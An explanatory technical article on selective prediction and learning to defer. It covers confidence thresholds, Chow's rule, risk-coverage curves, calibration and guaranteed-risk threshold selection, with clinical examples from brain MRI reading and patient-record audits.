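# Selective prediction and learning to defer: can decision gates be separated from confidence estimates?

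## What it means for a model to withhold an answer or hand it over

Selective prediction is the study of machine learning models that may decline to answer. A model that answers only when it is likely to be right makes fewer mistakes on the cases it answers, and a person or another system can handle the rest. When the declined cases go to a particular alternative, usually a human expert, researchers call this learning to defer. Either way, the system needs a rule for which cases to decline, usually a cut-off on the model's confidence in its answer. Other rules are possible, and a confidence cut-off works only if the confidence carries some information about errors.

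The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on the reject option, according to Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought it to deep networks. For language models, *DoC* (2026) lists ASPIRE (2023), which trains a separate component to judge a model's answers, and R-Tuning (2024), which fine-tunes a model to tell the questions it can answer from those it can't.

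### A model reads a brain scan

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which accept an image together with text, on whether a slice of a brain MRI shows a tumour or other gross abnormality. Each model received one slice, the question and two options in random order, and had to return one option and a confidence from 0 to 100. A rule then kept the answer if the confidence was at or above a cut-off, and sent the case to a clinician if it was below.

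The predictor produces the answer, the confidence score is the number attached to it, and the gate is the rule that decides whether to release it. When the gate blocks an answer, the system defers if the case goes to a named alternative, such as a clinician, and abstains if it does not. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes the two by what happens after the model declines, noting that in learning to defer, the fallback is usually a human expert whose performance the method explicitly models. The model's own chance of error can be enough for deciding whether to abstain, but when deciding whether to defer, there is reason to also consider how well the clinician would do.

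Real systems can have more options than these. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tests clinical language models, distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from handing the patient over. The terms also aren't standardized. In *DoC*, where a model follows a conversation between a clinician and a patient, DEFER means that the model holds off on a diagnosis while the conversation continues.

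A gate can come before the answer, and it need not involve a number. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) have a language model choose between SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE before it attempts a problem, and a stronger system takes the delegated ones. A gate can also arise by accident. In the MRI study, a reply that hit the length limit before reaching an answer counted as deferred. The model Qwen3.6-27B answered only 66.8% of slices with a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), but more than 99% with a limit of 8,192. The shorter limit would have sent about a third of the slices to a doctor for reasons unrelated to stated confidence.

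### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a gate performs. Write *n* for the number of cases, *c<sub>i</sub>* for the confidence on case *i*, and τ for the threshold. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the answer to case *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]$$

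$$\text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]\,e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]}$$

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, a wrong answer that the gate let through. Selective risk is the relevant error rate for a patient whose scan the model has just cleared.

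Suppose a model reads ten slices. The table below lists the results in order of confidence, and the last two columns give coverage and selective risk for a threshold set at that row's confidence.

| Case | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% |
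| 5 | 0.90 | wrong | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.65 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the model answers seven of the ten cases and gets one wrong, so coverage is 7/10 and selective risk is 1/7, or 14.3%. At 0.92, it answers four cases and gets all of them right, so coverage is 4/10 and selective risk is zero. The higher threshold sends three more slices to the doctor, including the one the model got wrong and two it had read correctly.

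Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that rejecting more examples lowers both risk and coverage, but risk does not always fall. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increases selective risk from 14.3% to 20%, because the gate discards two correct answers and keeps the mistake in case 5. Confident mistakes raise selective risk most at low coverage, where a cautious user would want to operate.

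The area under the curve summarizes all this in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the average of the selective risks at each step of coverage, which is 0.128 for the ten cases. If the three errors had the three lowest scores, the area would be 0.065. A score that ordered the cases at random would give 0.30 on average, the same as the error rate with no gate. The area also depends slightly on how it is calculated. Trapezoidal integration, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses, gives 0.113 on the same table, so it is safer to compare areas only within one paper.

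The area can show differences that accuracy does not. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared two image classifiers with their average on 917 images of cervical cells. The difference in accuracy between the average and the better single model was not statistically significant, but averaging cut the area from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and raised the share of images that the system could answer without any errors from 18.3% to 72.8%. However, this form of selective risk weights all errors equally. At full coverage, the averaged system missed 14 abnormal cells and the single model missed 10, a difference that could easily matter more than the area in cancer screening.

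A user also has to pick one point on the curve, and there may be no acceptable one. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues searched every threshold for each of the eight models and found none that selected a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less. With a 10% limit, the best model (Gemma-4-12B) could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. They chose thresholds knowing which answers were right, which makes the gate look better than it would in practice, so the failure at 5% is strong evidence. The main weakness is that the answer key came from tumour outlines drawn on several kinds of scan together, rather than from a radiologist's reading of each displayed slice, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. When the study restricted the test to large lesions and to negatives well away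 from any outlined area, none of the four models it rechecked could keep any slices at the 5% limit.

### Kinds of confidence, and what makes one good

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The ten-case model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 70%.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a threshold uses only this ranking. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. In the table, the right answer has the higher score in 17 of the 21 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.81.

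Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a language model gives to possible answer tokens. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.64, its confidence in A is 0.64.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in words or numbers when asked. The MRI study used stated confidence, which requires no access to the model's internals and is what a clinician would see on the screen. It distinguished correct tumour reports from false ones poorly. Across patients and healthy volunteers together, Gemma-4-12B stated an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it reported one that wasn't there.

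### Three ways to separate a gate from confidence

Whether a gate can be separated from a confidence estimate is at least three questions, and the answers can differ for the same system.

1. Is the gate a separate component? SelectiveNet, a 2019 network design that Rabanser describes, has one output for the answer and another for whether to release it, while a cut-off on the highest class probability needs no extra output.
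2. Does the gate use information that the confidence score lacks? *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a system for glaucoma screening, takes into account whether the human who would receive the case is likely to improve on the outcome.
3. Can one change while the other stays fixed? Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, raised a threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, which cut the share of answers kept from 67.9% to 56.0% and lifted their accuracy from 95.0% to 97.4%, with no retraining and no change to any probability.

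For an ordinary threshold, the answers are no, no and yes. For SelectiveNet, only the first answer is a clear yes. Its release output and answer output use the same internal representation of the input, so experiments are needed to determine whether the release output contains any information that the highest class probability lacks.

Even a simple gate can use information that the confidence estimate lacks. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried a rule that ignores confidence and looks only at the answer, for example by accepting every "tumour" and referring every "no tumour". With up to 20% errors allowed on the glioma patients' slices, this rule kept 51.9% of slices for Gemma-4-12B, compared with 48.3% for the best confidence threshold. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model, it kept 35.2%, while no confidence threshold kept any.

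This result supports only a limited conclusion. For Qwen3.6-27B it was reversed, with 57.8% for the threshold and 0% for the answer-only rule, because the rule's error rate missed the target by a quarter of a percentage point. The answer-only rule's reliability also depends heavily on how common tumours are. About 70% of these slices were positive, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculate that if only 10% were, Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers would be wrong 81% of the time.

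The third question applies both to changing the confidence estimates and to changing the gate. Recalibration can change every confidence value while preserving their order, and if the threshold moves with the values, the gate accepts the same cases. Changing the gate is harder when it shares weights with the predictor, because training the gate can damage the predictor. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving and delegating. Fine-tuning on bare labels preserved an average of 33.7% of the original mathematics performance across six models, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices preserved about 100%.

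### A threshold outside the model and an "I don't know" inside it

Allahyar and colleagues also distinguish a rule that the caller applies from an option that the model picks. GLiDE is a family of models that assign a probability to each answer on a list. The caller, meaning the person or program using the model, can refuse any answer whose probability falls below a threshold. The threshold can take any value, so a hospital and a web shop could set different ones for the same model. Alternatively, the list can include "I don't know", which the model selects whenever it has the highest probability.

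Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to answer A, 0.25 to answer B and 0.35 to "I don't know". It selects A, but a caller with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the answer. If the probabilities are instead 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, the model selects "I don't know", and lowering the caller's threshold doesn't produce an answer. Allahyar and colleagues point out that an application can use both an "I don't know" option and a caller's threshold.

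When "I don't know" is an option the model can select, the gate is not a separate component. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) mentions earlier work of this type, in which the model scores rejection as one more action. The probability of "I don't know" depends on what the model learned in training, so making the model more cautious takes more training. A caller could set a cut-off on that probability, but that would again be a threshold outside the model. A gate inside the model can still depend on confidence. For knowledge questions, Allahyar and colleagues used the correctness and confidence of the model they started from to decide when the training target should favour "I don't know". Confidence therefore influenced the gate during training, even though no confidence threshold applies when the model selects the option.

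Allahyar and colleagues call the caller's threshold deferral and the option the model can select abstention. This differs from a distinction based on who takes over, since an application can send every "I don't know" to a doctor. In the MRI study, a reply of UNSURE likewise counted as deferred, as did a low number. The models almost never replied UNSURE. Six of the eight answered essentially every slice and the other two answered more than 99%, although even the most accurate model was right on only about two thirds of the glioma patients' slices.

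## When a threshold on confidence is the best possible gate

A threshold on confidence is one of the simplest gates, and under some conditions no other gate can beat it. The proof is short and goes back to Chow. A more complicated gate is worth building only if one of the proof's assumptions fails.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs $c$ on every case. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer to a given case is right. Answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, while declining costs $c$ for certain, so answering is at least as cheap when

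$$1-p\le c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge 1-c.$$

If sending a scan to a clinician is a fifth as bad as misreading it, the model should answer whenever it is at least 80% likely to be right. At exactly 80%, answering and deferring are equally good.

The model also has to pick an answer. The expected loss from answering falls as $p$ rises, so the best answer is the most probable one, and $p$ is then the highest class probability. The average loss over all cases is the sum of the expected losses in individual cases, weighted by how common each case is. Chow's rule minimizes the expected loss in every case, so no other rule that uses the same inputs can have a lower average loss.

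The penalty $c$ for declining is normally below one half. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model would never decline if the penalty were higher.

The same rule appears in a different form when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and declining earns nothing. Answering has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$, which is zero or more when

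$$p\ge\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $L=1$, 0.9 for $L=9$, and 0.99 for $L=99$. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1+L$, so this scoring is equivalent to assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and $c=1/(1+L)$ to declining. Researchers sometimes write penalties like these into a language model's instructions.

The proof's most important assumption is that the gate has access to $p$, the true probability of being right given the input, whereas a real model has only an estimate. The proof also assigns the same loss to every error, but the argument still holds if $1-p$ is replaced with the answer's expected loss, known as its conditional risk. However, if the loss from declining varies from case to case, as it can when a clinician takes over, there may be no single optimal cut-off on $p$.

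The thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) reports a 2016 argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that abstaining on low confidence is generally suboptimal unless the learned predictor is the Bayes classifier, which gives the best answer under the true probabilities. This is compatible with Chow's proof, because Chow showed that a cut-off on the true chance of error is optimal. A cut-off on a trained model's score may still be suboptimal, which is one motive for training the gate separately from the classifier.

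A gate can also follow Chow's rule without estimating $p$. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold $p$ falls. With $c=0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. For a two-class problem, they propose a strict classifier that predicts "positive" only if the probability of a positive exceeds $1-c$, and a lenient one that predicts "positive" if it exceeds $c$. The system gives their answer when they agree and declines when they disagree. In the ideal case, this reproduces Chow's rule exactly. However, $c$ is part of the training objective, so a user whose costs change has to retrain the classifiers.

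### A price, a cap or a floor

Often nobody can say how bad a referral is compared with a misdiagnosis. Pietraszek proposed two alternatives in 2005 that don't require this comparison. The user can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that all three forms lead to the same kind of gate, which accepts a case when its conditional risk is below some cut-off and declines when it is above. The gate may have to accept a random share of the cases exactly at the cut-off, but this matters only when many cases have that same risk. For any fixed classifier, even a poor one, a cut-off on that classifier's own true conditional risk is optimal.

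The forms differ, sometimes greatly, in where the cut-off falls. Suppose cases come in five equally common groups, with error probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

| What the user fixes | What the best gate accepts | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining costs 0.10 | The 1% and 5% groups; the 10% group is a toss-up | 40% to 60% | 3% to 5.3% |
| Selective risk at most 10% | The first four groups and about 13% of the last | 82.7% | 10% |
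| Coverage at least 80% | The first four groups | 80% | 9% |

A 10% cap on the average error rate among accepted cases gives roughly twice the coverage of the strictest rule based on a 0.10 penalty for abstaining, although the two settings sound similar. The cap allows some cases with a 40% chance of error because safer cases bring the average down. In general, the cut-off for an individual case is never lower than the cap on the average. A 10% cap in a clinic therefore doesn't guarantee that each patient's chance of error is at most 10%.

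The optimal gate is always a cut-off on conditional risk, so it depends only on how cases rank by risk. The paper calls a score that gives this ranking a "proper uncertainty score" and shows that such a score is enough to build the optimal gate, whatever its actual values. The cut-off must still be chosen for the particular score. The proofs derive it on the assumption that the whole distribution of cases is known. In practice, one has to estimate the cut-off from a sample, so any guarantee must allow for sampling error.

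The data needed to set the threshold depends on the form of the problem. If coverage must be at least 80%, unlabelled cases are enough, because the threshold is the score that 80% of cases exceed. A cap on risk requires cases with known answers. A penalty for abstaining requires either known answers or scores that can be read directly as probabilities.

### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

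Suppose a model answers 100 cases and gets 80 right, and each answer has two confidence scores. Score A is 0.8 on every case. Score B is 0.99 on the 80 right answers and 0.95 on the 20 wrong ones.

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for selection, because any cut-off up to 0.8 releases all 100 answers and any higher cut-off releases none. Its AUROC is 0.5.

Score B is badly calibrated. It averages 98%, while accuracy is only 80%, and every answer with a score of 95% is wrong. But it ranks every right answer above every wrong one (an AUROC of 1), so a threshold of 97% gives 80% coverage with no errors.

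If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the formula puts the threshold at 0.9. All 100 of B's scores are above 0.9, so all 20 errors pass the gate.

| Score | Cut-off | Answers released | Errors released | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 100 | 20 | −100 |
| B | 0.97 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With the threshold taken from the costs, the score that can't rank at all finishes 100 points ahead of the score that ranks perfectly. This happens because a calibrated score equals the probability of being right among the cases that receive it. Chow's argument therefore applies directly, and the cost threshold is the best way to use that score alone. For score A, that means never answering, because each answer would lose a point on average. Calibration keeps the user from acting on a misleading score, but a calibrated score can still be uninformative.

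So calibration matters when someone sets the threshold from costs and doesn't check it against outcomes. Even then, the confidence values only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Ranking is enough when the user can choose the threshold from results on labelled cases, or only needs a certain level of coverage. B is also much easier to repair than A. A few labelled cases would show that 0.99 should be changed to 1 and 0.95 to 0, and the 0.9 threshold would then work perfectly. A gives every case the same value, so changing that value can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Improving A takes new information about the cases.

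### Temperature scaling can change the order

Most recalibration methods, like the repair to B, change the scores but not their order, so they can't improve selection. Some can make it worse, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, which erases their order, so the gate has to choose among them at random.

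Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ first:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, which reduces overconfidence. The most probable class stays the same. With two classes, the order of the cases by confidence doesn't change either, because the top probability depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by $T$ doesn't change which is larger.

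With more classes, the order can change. For example, one case might have logits of 1.7 and 0 for two classes and negligible probability for the others, while a second case has logits of 3, 0, 0 and 0.

| Case | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| One serious rival: (1.7, 0) | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Three weaker rivals: (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.87 | 0.41 |

At temperature 1 a gate would accept the second case before the first, and at temperature 4 it would do the reverse. The order changes because raising the temperature gives every rival class a larger share of the probability, and the second case has three rivals. The switch happens at a temperature of about 1.18, which isn't extreme.

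Rabanser and Papernot give a similar three-class example but expect swaps to matter for very few inputs, since two cases swap only at isolated temperatures and only if their logits are "finely tuned". That seems too strong, because the two cases above cross at a single temperature but stay swapped at every higher one, and small changes to the logits would not undo the swap. The experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three kinds of network but left their selective performance largely unchanged. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Zhu and colleagues had earlier argued, in 2022, that calibration may harm selection, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can help it.

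### Why the best possible gate can still be far from perfect

Chow's gate is the best possible gate that uses only the information in the input. A perfect gate would release every right answer before any wrong one. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ with no gate, its accuracy with a perfect gate would be 100% up to coverage $a$, and $a/k$ at any higher coverage $k$.

Rabanser and Papernot measure real gates by their distance from this ideal. For the model that read ten slices and got seven right, a perfect gate at 80% coverage would be 7/8 (87.5%) accurate. The actual accuracy was 75%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. At full coverage the gap is always zero because the gate rejects nothing.

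They attribute the gap to five causes:

- Some inputs don't settle the answer. Two experts may read the same blurred slice differently, and no model can know which reading the answer key will contain.
- The classifier may be too simple to find the best answer even where the input does settle it.
- The confidence score may put cases in the wrong order.
- A finite sample makes both the threshold and the measured accuracy somewhat random.
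- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the cases in use may differ from those in training.

Score A shows why the causes are hard to tell apart from outside, because its scores and outcomes look the same in both of the following cases. If the inputs support nothing better than an 80% chance on every case, a model that made full use of them would output exactly A's scores, and no gate working from those inputs could improve on A. If a score like B is possible, A's whole gap is a ranking error.

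Rabanser and Papernot also write the causes as terms in an inequality meant to bound the gap, but as printed it doesn't hold for every classifier. In a two-class problem where every input has a 10% chance of being positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" has a gap of 0.9 at 10% coverage, while the terms for noise, classifier and ranking add up to 0.1. The list of causes is still useful for diagnosis, but the sum of the terms is not a reliable bound for a poor classifier.

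Their experiments vary one cause at a time where possible. On artificial data, adding noise or using a simpler model widened the gap. On CIFAR-100, with the type of network held fixed, a deep ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks, improved selection the most. Averaging can reorder the cases because the networks disagree more on some inputs than on others, and a single network's top probability does not capture that disagreement.

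To test directly for missing information, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small extra network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether each answer would be wrong. They compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, the extra network gained little over the course of training. On CIFAR-100 it gained considerably over a single network's confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but not over the ensemble's. They interpret such a gain as a sign of poor ranking, but it can also come from poor calibration. For example, an extra network that predicted score B's errors perfectly would cut the squared error by about 0.18, even though B already ranks every case correctly. The gain on CIFAR-100 persisted after temperature scaling, which makes poor calibration a less likely explanation there but doesn't rule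 it out.

The evidence on language models is thinner. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), using the probability of the first answer token as confidence. They report the area of the gap over all levels of coverage and conclude that a larger model narrows it. Part of any such change comes from accuracy alone, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer to rank wrongly. A score that ordered cases at random would leave an area of $-a\ln a$, which the last two columns below use for comparison.

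| Model and test | Accuracy | Area of the gap | Area with random order | Share of random gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

In this comparison, the larger model makes fewer mistakes but is no better at ranking them. Two models and one kind of score can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have a better gate.

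The difficulty of the questions made a much bigger difference. For the 4B model on MMLU, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Random ordering gives an area of at most about 0.37 at any accuracy, so confidence removed little of the gap on the noisiest questions. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the contrast to irreducible noise. But they sorted the questions by how far humans and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also includes questions that are hard but have a clear answer. A stronger model could narrow the gap on those questions, though not on ambiguous ones.

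The gap also widened when the test images differed from the training images. Selective accuracy fell further below that of a perfect gate as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily with blur, noise or simulated weather. The same happened when a cancer detector received tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied none of its training data. In both cases the classifiers made confident mistakes, so a threshold that suited the original images could let through many more errors on the new ones.

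## Choosing a threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate

A hospital that wants at most 5% of released answers to be wrong has to choose its threshold using a sample of labelled cases. A threshold that gives a 4% error rate on the sample may give 7% on the next thousand patients. Trying many thresholds makes this more likely, because the one that looks best on the sample may do so by chance.

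### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv compare the limit with an upper bound on the error rate, instead of with the rate they observe. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The user chooses a limit on selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The steps are as follows:

1. Take labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
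2. Set a threshold at the middle case. Count the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
3. Calculate an upper bound, $b$, on the true error rate of accepted cases.
4. If $b$ is below the limit, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases require 13 thresholds.
5. Keep the lowest threshold whose bound was below the limit.

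The bound in step 3 is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta'$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases if the true error rate were $b$. If the true rate were higher than $b$, this probability would be less than δ′.

With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta'$. At δ′ = 0.05, keeping the bound below 1% then takes at least 299 accepted cases, which give a bound of 0.997%. With one error, it takes at least 473.

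These figures apply to one threshold fixed in advance. If the user tests ten thresholds, each with a 5% chance of giving a misleading bound, the chance of at least one misleading bound can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each of the ten gets δ′ = 0.005 and the overall chance stays at or below 5%. Supporting the same claim of a 1% error limit then requires 528 error-free cases.

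Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled cases, a 5% limit and δ = 0.05. It fixes five thresholds in advance, which gives each a δ′ of 0.01.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% | yes |
| 0.90 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.3% | yes |
| 0.80 | 600 | 21 | 3.5% | 5.7% | no |
| 0.70 | 800 | 44 | 5.5% | 7.7% | no |
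| 0.50 | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% | 11.3% | no |

The hospital picks 0.90 and releases 40% of the answers. It rejects 0.80 because 21 errors in 600 cases, an observed rate of 3.5%, are compatible with a true rate above 5%. With ten times as many cases and the same observed rate, the upper bound on the true rate would fall to about 4.1%, and the hospital could use 0.80 and release 60%.

As printed, the original procedure returns the last threshold it tried, which may not have met the limit. Step 5 above corrects this. The proof also treats each threshold as fixed, although the search uses the labels to decide which one to try next. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the whole grid of thresholds before looking at the outcomes. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the limit is unattainable.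 However, the paper's printed algorithm does not match its theorem, because it scans every score in the sample and omits the correction for doing so.

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments on photographs, the error rate on fresh test images was below the bound in all 38 runs. The best-known result is for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, where a network's five guesses missed the right label on 1.89% of accepted images at 59% coverage. The method is sound, but the paper's bound of 2% with 99.9% confidence looks too tight. The gate accepted about 14,800 images during selection, with 1.81% errors, for which the equation above gives a bound of about 2.3%. A bound of 2% would correspond to roughly 95% confidence, even without correcting for trying several thresholds.

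The same bound works with scores that come from outside the model. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin checked quotations from Islamic scripture using the disagreement among seven sets of language-model outputs. They abstained on the 44% of cases where disagreement was high and reached 94% accuracy on the rest.

### Conformal abstention limits a different error rate

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use another method, conformal risk control. They sample several answers to each question, and the confidence score is the number of answers that agree with the chosen one. They then count the wrong answers, $E$, that a threshold would release among $n$ calibration questions, and choose the lowest threshold for which

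$$\frac{E+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where α is the limit. The added 1 treats the next question as if the model will get it wrong. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

The denominator includes every question, answered or not. For the hospital's 1,000 cases, the 0.70 threshold releases 44 errors. Adding one to both counts gives 45/1,001, or 4.5%, so the threshold passes a 5% limit. The model would then answer 800 cases, or 80%, and get 5.5% of those answers wrong. With the same data and nominal limit, the binomial bound releases 40% of the answers. That bound is more useful to a patient who receives an answer, because it limits the error rate among answers.

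Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to selective risk, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold never increases the number of errors released per question asked, but it can increase selective risk, as in the ten-slice example.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over draws of the calibration sample, so a particular sample could produce a threshold with a risk above the limit. With a limit of 5%, the guarantee directly implies only that the risk has at most a 10% chance of reaching 50%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe methods whose guarantees hold with high probability. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, a standard version adds a safety margin of 3.9 percentage points to the observed rate, while the average guarantee needs about 0.1.

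The binomial bound holds with high probability over the labelled sample, but it assumes independent cases from a fixed population. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption because it permits some kinds of dependence. Both methods also depend on how an error is defined. For longer answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an answer matched the reference, so the guarantee limits the rate of answers that the judge labels as mismatches.

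Other conformal methods give guarantees that are less closely related to selective risk. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) reports meeting a 90% coverage target, but "coverage" there measures how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one, not how often a released answer is right.

### What happens when the score is uninformative

None of these proofs requires a good confidence score. Suppose a model gets 20% of cases wrong and its score is random. Every threshold accepts a random subset of the cases, with a selective risk of 20%. If the limit is 5%, no threshold meets it, and the binomial procedure has at most a δ chance of certifying one by mistake, so it will almost always withhold everything. If the limit is 25%, the procedure will certify the lowest threshold given a large enough sample, and the gate will release everything. The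 guarantee holds in both cases, but no threshold makes the released answers more accurate than the rest.

With the same random score, conformal abstention instead answers about a quarter of the questions and gets 20% of those wrong, so 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer. This meets the limit even though the method refuses questions at random. A low rate of wrong answers across all questions is therefore not evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

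### Choosing a policy on some cases and testing it on others

Another way to avoid the correction for many thresholds is to try them on one set of cases, fix one and test it once on another set. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build an evaluation framework, READY, around this separation. They had 16 AI agents audit patient records, for example to decide whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. The gate accepted an audit if the agent's stated confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise sent it to a clinician. The researchers chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375.

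Their target concerns the whole system:

$$\text{reliability}=\text{coverage}\times\text{accuracy when accepted}+(1-\text{coverage})\times 0.9$$

The 0.9 success rate for human review was assumed, not measured. A policy qualifies only if a 95% lower bound on its reliability meets or exceeds the target.

At a target of 76%, an agent running on GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%. It did not qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would not have changed that, because they would have seen so few of the cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five values and had an AUROC of 0.563, close to chance. To leave a safety margin, Chatrath and colleagues looked for thresholds that reached 81% on the first 375 cases, five points above the target. With such a weak score, the only threshold that did so for Gemini-3.1-Pro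 sent every audit to a clinician. The system qualified only because its reliability was then exactly 90%, the rate they had assumed for the clinicians.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of gate quality, with a correlation of −0.12 with AUROC across the 16 systems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the first set of cases, but to qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Coarse confidence values can cause part of such a gap because they force some systems to review more cases than the target requires.

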